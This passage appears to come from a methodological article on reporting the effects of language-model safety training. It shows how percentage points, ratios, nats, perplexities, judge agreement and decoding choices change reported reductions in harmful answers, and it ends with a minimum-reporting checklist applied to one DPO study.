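| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 Thinking | Share of unsafe responses with moderate or high harm | The model's own unsafe responses | Percent | o3 | Biology prompts | 42.7% to 14.7% |
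| Razin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Refusal rate | The model's own | Percent | Chat model before DPO | Unsafe prompts used in training | 74.4% to 33.4% |

The last row is a change for the worse. The first is a 280-billion-fold reduction, but only for particular texts.

### Percentages and percentage points

Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a model that reasoning training had made much more likely to answer harmful questions. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a short fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. They then tested it on 1,000 questions, and a moderation model judged the answers. The share of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%.

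The paper describes the drop from 60.4% to 0.8% as a reduction "by 59.6%", but 59.6 is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 98.7%, or about 75-fold. A relative reduction of 59.6% would have left a rate of 24.4%. Training on a second dataset, SafeChain, which has longer reasoning before each answer, lowered the rate only to 30.8%. That is a drop of 29.6 points (the paper gives 29.1%), or a relative reduction of 49%.

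Points and ratios can also rank results differently. These are the harmful-answer rates for all three reasoning models before and after training on the short refusals:

| Model | Before | After | Fall in points | Falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 59.6 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7% | 6.3% | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

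Training lowered the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers by more percentage points than LIMO's, but the reduction as a ratio was three times as large for LIMO. Ratios are also less certain when the final rate is low. The final rate of 0.8% for s1.1-32B represents only 8 harmful answers, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.35% to 1.6%. Even if the starting rate were known exactly, the reduction could be anywhere from 38-fold to 175-fold.

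The choice of comparison model can even reverse the result. All three reasoning models come from one instruction-tuned Qwen model, which gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B is 14.1 points worse than that Qwen model but 29.6 points better than it was just before safety training. Only the second difference measures the effect of the safety training.

Yuan and colleagues use several conventions in one paper. On requests with unclear intent, GPT-5 Thinking was 9 percentage points safer than o3 when a model graded the responses. In relative terms, human reviewers gave their harshest rating, clearly unsafe, 50% less often to GPT-5 Thinking than to o3, and 33% less often to the model trained with the new method than to its matched counterpart trained with the old one.

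The biology figures in the table are the percentage of unsafe responses that were seriously harmful, which fell 2.9-fold, from 42.7% for o3 to 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. The chance of a seriously harmful response is this percentage multiplied by the share of all responses that are unsafe. Seriously harmful responses would have become 5.8 times rarer if that share had also halved, but slightly more common if it had tripled. GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe responses to these prompts than o3 did, so the true reduction is larger than 2.9-fold.

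### Perplexities that hide a large difference

Yang and colleagues report that the average log-likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses on test data fell after DPO, but they plot the distributions without giving the averages. The only likelihood figures they give are two perplexities for chosen responses, 18.996 after DPO and 4.475 after DPO-Shift with a weight of 0.95 on the rejected response.

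The difference is 1.45 nats per token. Over 100 tokens, that would make a chosen response about 10⁶³ times less likely under the DPO model, which is surprisingly large for a 5% change in one weight. If the figures are averages of each response's perplexity, a few very unlikely responses could account for much of the difference. Either way, the figures compare two trained models on good answers to general requests, so they don't measure how much safety training lowers the likelihood of harmful text.

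### One result under several conventions

Mouiche's drop of 26.35 nats can be stated in at least ten ways. The table assumes a 100-token response that starts at a log-probability of −150, and it uses the beta of 0.1 that Mouiche reports.

| Convention | Result | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nats | 26.35 | |
| Bits | 38.0 | |
| Factor by which the text's probability falls | 2.8 × 10¹¹ (about 10¹¹·⁴) | |
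| Relative fall in the text's probability | 99.99999999964% | |
| Nats per token | 0.26 | Length |
| Fall in the typical token's probability | 23% | Length |
| Rise in perplexity | 30% | Length |
| Logged DPO reward | −2.6 | Beta |
| Relative change in log-probability | 17.6% | Starting log-probability |
| Fall in the text's probability, in percentage points | 7 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | Starting log-probability |

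The 23% depends heavily on the assumed response length. It would be 41% for a 50-token response and 8% for a 300-token one. The 23% describes a typical token in a rejected response, whereas Huang and colleagues' 59.6% describes how often a model gives harmful answers, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which training had the larger effect.

### How much each choice can contribute

The next table gives estimates, in powers of ten, of how much each choice could change a reported result. The first six rows use results from real models, though the third assumes a length of 100 tokens. The last four rows use invented examples, three of them from earlier sections, so they show only what is possible.

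| Source of spread | Powers of ten | Where the estimate comes from | What a conversion needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which texts are scored | 14.5 | Pythia-410M: "argmax" output against unrelated text | No conversion possible |
| Which model is trained | 13 | Same method on Qwen-0.5B and LLaMA-7B | No conversion possible |
| Sum or average per token | 11 | The 26.35 nats above | Length |
| Wording of the request | 8.5 | Phi-4's harmful mass on one query, original against worst of 25 rewrites | No conversion possible |
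| Greedy decoding or any of 10,000 samples | 1.7 | Llama-3.1-8B: 1.6% against 74.0% of queries | No conversion possible |
| Whether partial answers count as harmful | 0.5 | Llama-3.1-8B: 5.9% against 16.8% | Separate counts |
| Comparison model | 16.5 | One training stage against all three | Scores of the same texts under the other model |
| Mean of logs or log of the mean | 4 | Harmful answers after sampled reasoning | Each sample's result |
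| Judge errors | 2 | 1% false alarms when harm is rare | Very precise error rates |
| Percentage points or ratio | No limit | A fall from 1% to nearly zero is always about 1 point | Both rates |

These estimates can't be added up, because they come from different experiments and some choices overlap. The choice of text should still rank first. The changes Mouiche reports for the "argmax" output and for unrelated text differ by 33.4 nats, even though both come from the same two models.

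The effect of wording is harder to interpret. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, one model's harmful mass differed by a factor of 300 million between two wordings. The reduction would differ that much only if safety training worked much better on one wording than on the other. If evaluators use the same wordings for the models with and without safety training, part of the effect cancels, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

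The error from averaging logs grows quickly when training helps some prompts more than others. Suppose all prompts start with the same harmful mass, and the log reductions are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. The average harmful mass then falls by only

$$m-\frac{s^2}{2}\ \text{nats}$$

With m = 10 and s = 3, the average log reduction corresponds to a 22,000-fold fall, but the share of harmful responses that users see falls by 5.5 nats, or 245-fold. With s = 6, the same formula gives an increase of 8 nats, which is possible only if the starting probability of a harmful response is very small, since it can't rise above 1. In practice, using the results for each prompt is more reliable than using a formula.

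Decoding matters less if each prompt gets only one response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four chat models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the five labels differed for 5.1% of requests under greedy decoding and 23.6% at temperature 1. Labels can differ even under greedy decoding because it isn't perfectly repeatable on GPUs and the judge can label the same response differently. But the overall compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that responses at that temperature may be too incoherent to comply.

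The harmful rate also depends on whether partial answers count as harmful. In Larsen's closer look at Llama-3.1-8B, 5.9% of responses complied fully and another 10.9% gave partial answers, so the rate is either 5.9% or 16.8%. The definition affects ratios too. Gemma 3 12B complied fully about seven times as often as Qwen 3 8B (7.1% against 1.0%), but the ratio falls to 2.9 if partial answers also count. The definition could similarly change the measured reduction when one model is compared before and after safety training, especially if the training replaces full answers with partial ones.

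A second judge agreed with the first on 89.1% of the responses that both labelled. Because most responses are refusals, the judges would often agree by chance. The paper's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) is 0.62, which implies a chance agreement of about 71%. The judges probably disagreed mostly on borderline responses, which have the most influence on a low harmful rate.

The mix of prompts can matter just as much. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found a compliance rate of 45.9% on the 112 requests about copyrighted material. If this figure is based on the same labels as the 5.9%, those requests account for nearly all cases of full compliance, and a test set without them would have given a rate close to zero. Benchmarks also differ in what they count as harmful. One answer that Huang and colleagues present as harmful just gives a Spanish swear word. *Comparison requires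 valid measurement* (2026) objects to a claim that jailbreaks succeed most often on political requests, at over 80%, on the grounds that some of the prompts labelled harmful aren't harmful.

### Which differences can be converted

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) relies on a distinction between rates that measure different things and inaccurate measurements of the same behaviour. In a third case, two papers measure the same thing accurately but report it using different conventions. Readers can remove these differences if the papers report the quantities listed in the last columns of the two previous tables, such as text lengths, beta or the rates before and after training.

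You can't calculate the change in harmful mass from the drop in likelihood of a dataset's rejected responses, a result from greedy decoding, or the share of queries that produce at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. You also can't convert a result for one wording into a result for another. Both require running the models again.

Mouiche's 26.35 nats is a drop on particular texts, which often contain nothing harmful. Huang and colleagues report a 75-fold reduction, or 4.3 nats, in the rate of harmful answers across 1,000 questions. Because the two figures measure different things, the 22-nat difference between them does not mean that Mouiche's training was more effective.

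### A minimum report

Two studies can be compared if both give the seven items below. The table shows which of these Mouiche gives for standard DPO on Pythia-410M. The missing items limit what others can conclude about harm, but they aren't necessarily faults in the paper, because Mouiche set out to compare training methods rather than to measure safety.

| What to report | What Mouiche reports | What is missing |
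|---|---|---|
| Both models and all training between them | A supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, then DPO on 5,001 Anthropic-HH pairs for 5 epochs with beta at 0.1 | A separate comparison for the safety data |
| The scored texts: who wrote them, how many there are, and how harmful ones were selected | Held-out rejected responses from Anthropic-HH | The number of texts and a filter for harm |
| The summed drop, text lengths and treatment of the end token | The mean summed drop | Lengths and treatment of the end token |
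| The exact prompt string and where scoring starts | A sample dialogue | The full string and the starting point |
| Drops on refusals and harmless or scrambled text | Drops on chosen, unrelated and scrambled responses | A separate figure for refusals |
| Harmful responses before and after, as counts, with decoding settings and judge | Judges' preferences between answers to 30 general prompts | Any count of harmful responses |
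| Uncertainty from the choice of texts and from repeated training | Single values | Intervals and repeated runs |

Without the response lengths, readers cannot convert 26.35 nats into a per-token figure. The lack of an uncertainty estimate may matter more. The drop on chosen responses differs by about 7 nats between the main results and a sensitivity analysis. If the figure for rejected responses varied as much, the reported reduction could change by a factor of about 1,200.

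Mouiche reports the changes for chosen and rejected responses and the margin between them, which should equal the change for chosen responses minus the change for rejected ones. It does, apart from rounding, for 14 of the 15 methods, including standard DPO. For DPO after extended supervised fine-tuning, the two changes give a margin of 11.06 nats, but the paper prints 8.86.

The most important missing measurement is the count of harmful responses. Someone could take a few hundred harmful prompts from the held-out part of Anthropic-HH, sample one response to each at temperature 1 from the checkpoints before and after DPO, and have a judge label each response as harmful or not. This would take little compute because Pythia-410M is small, and the checkpoint before DPO probably complies often enough for a few hundred prompts to show a large change.
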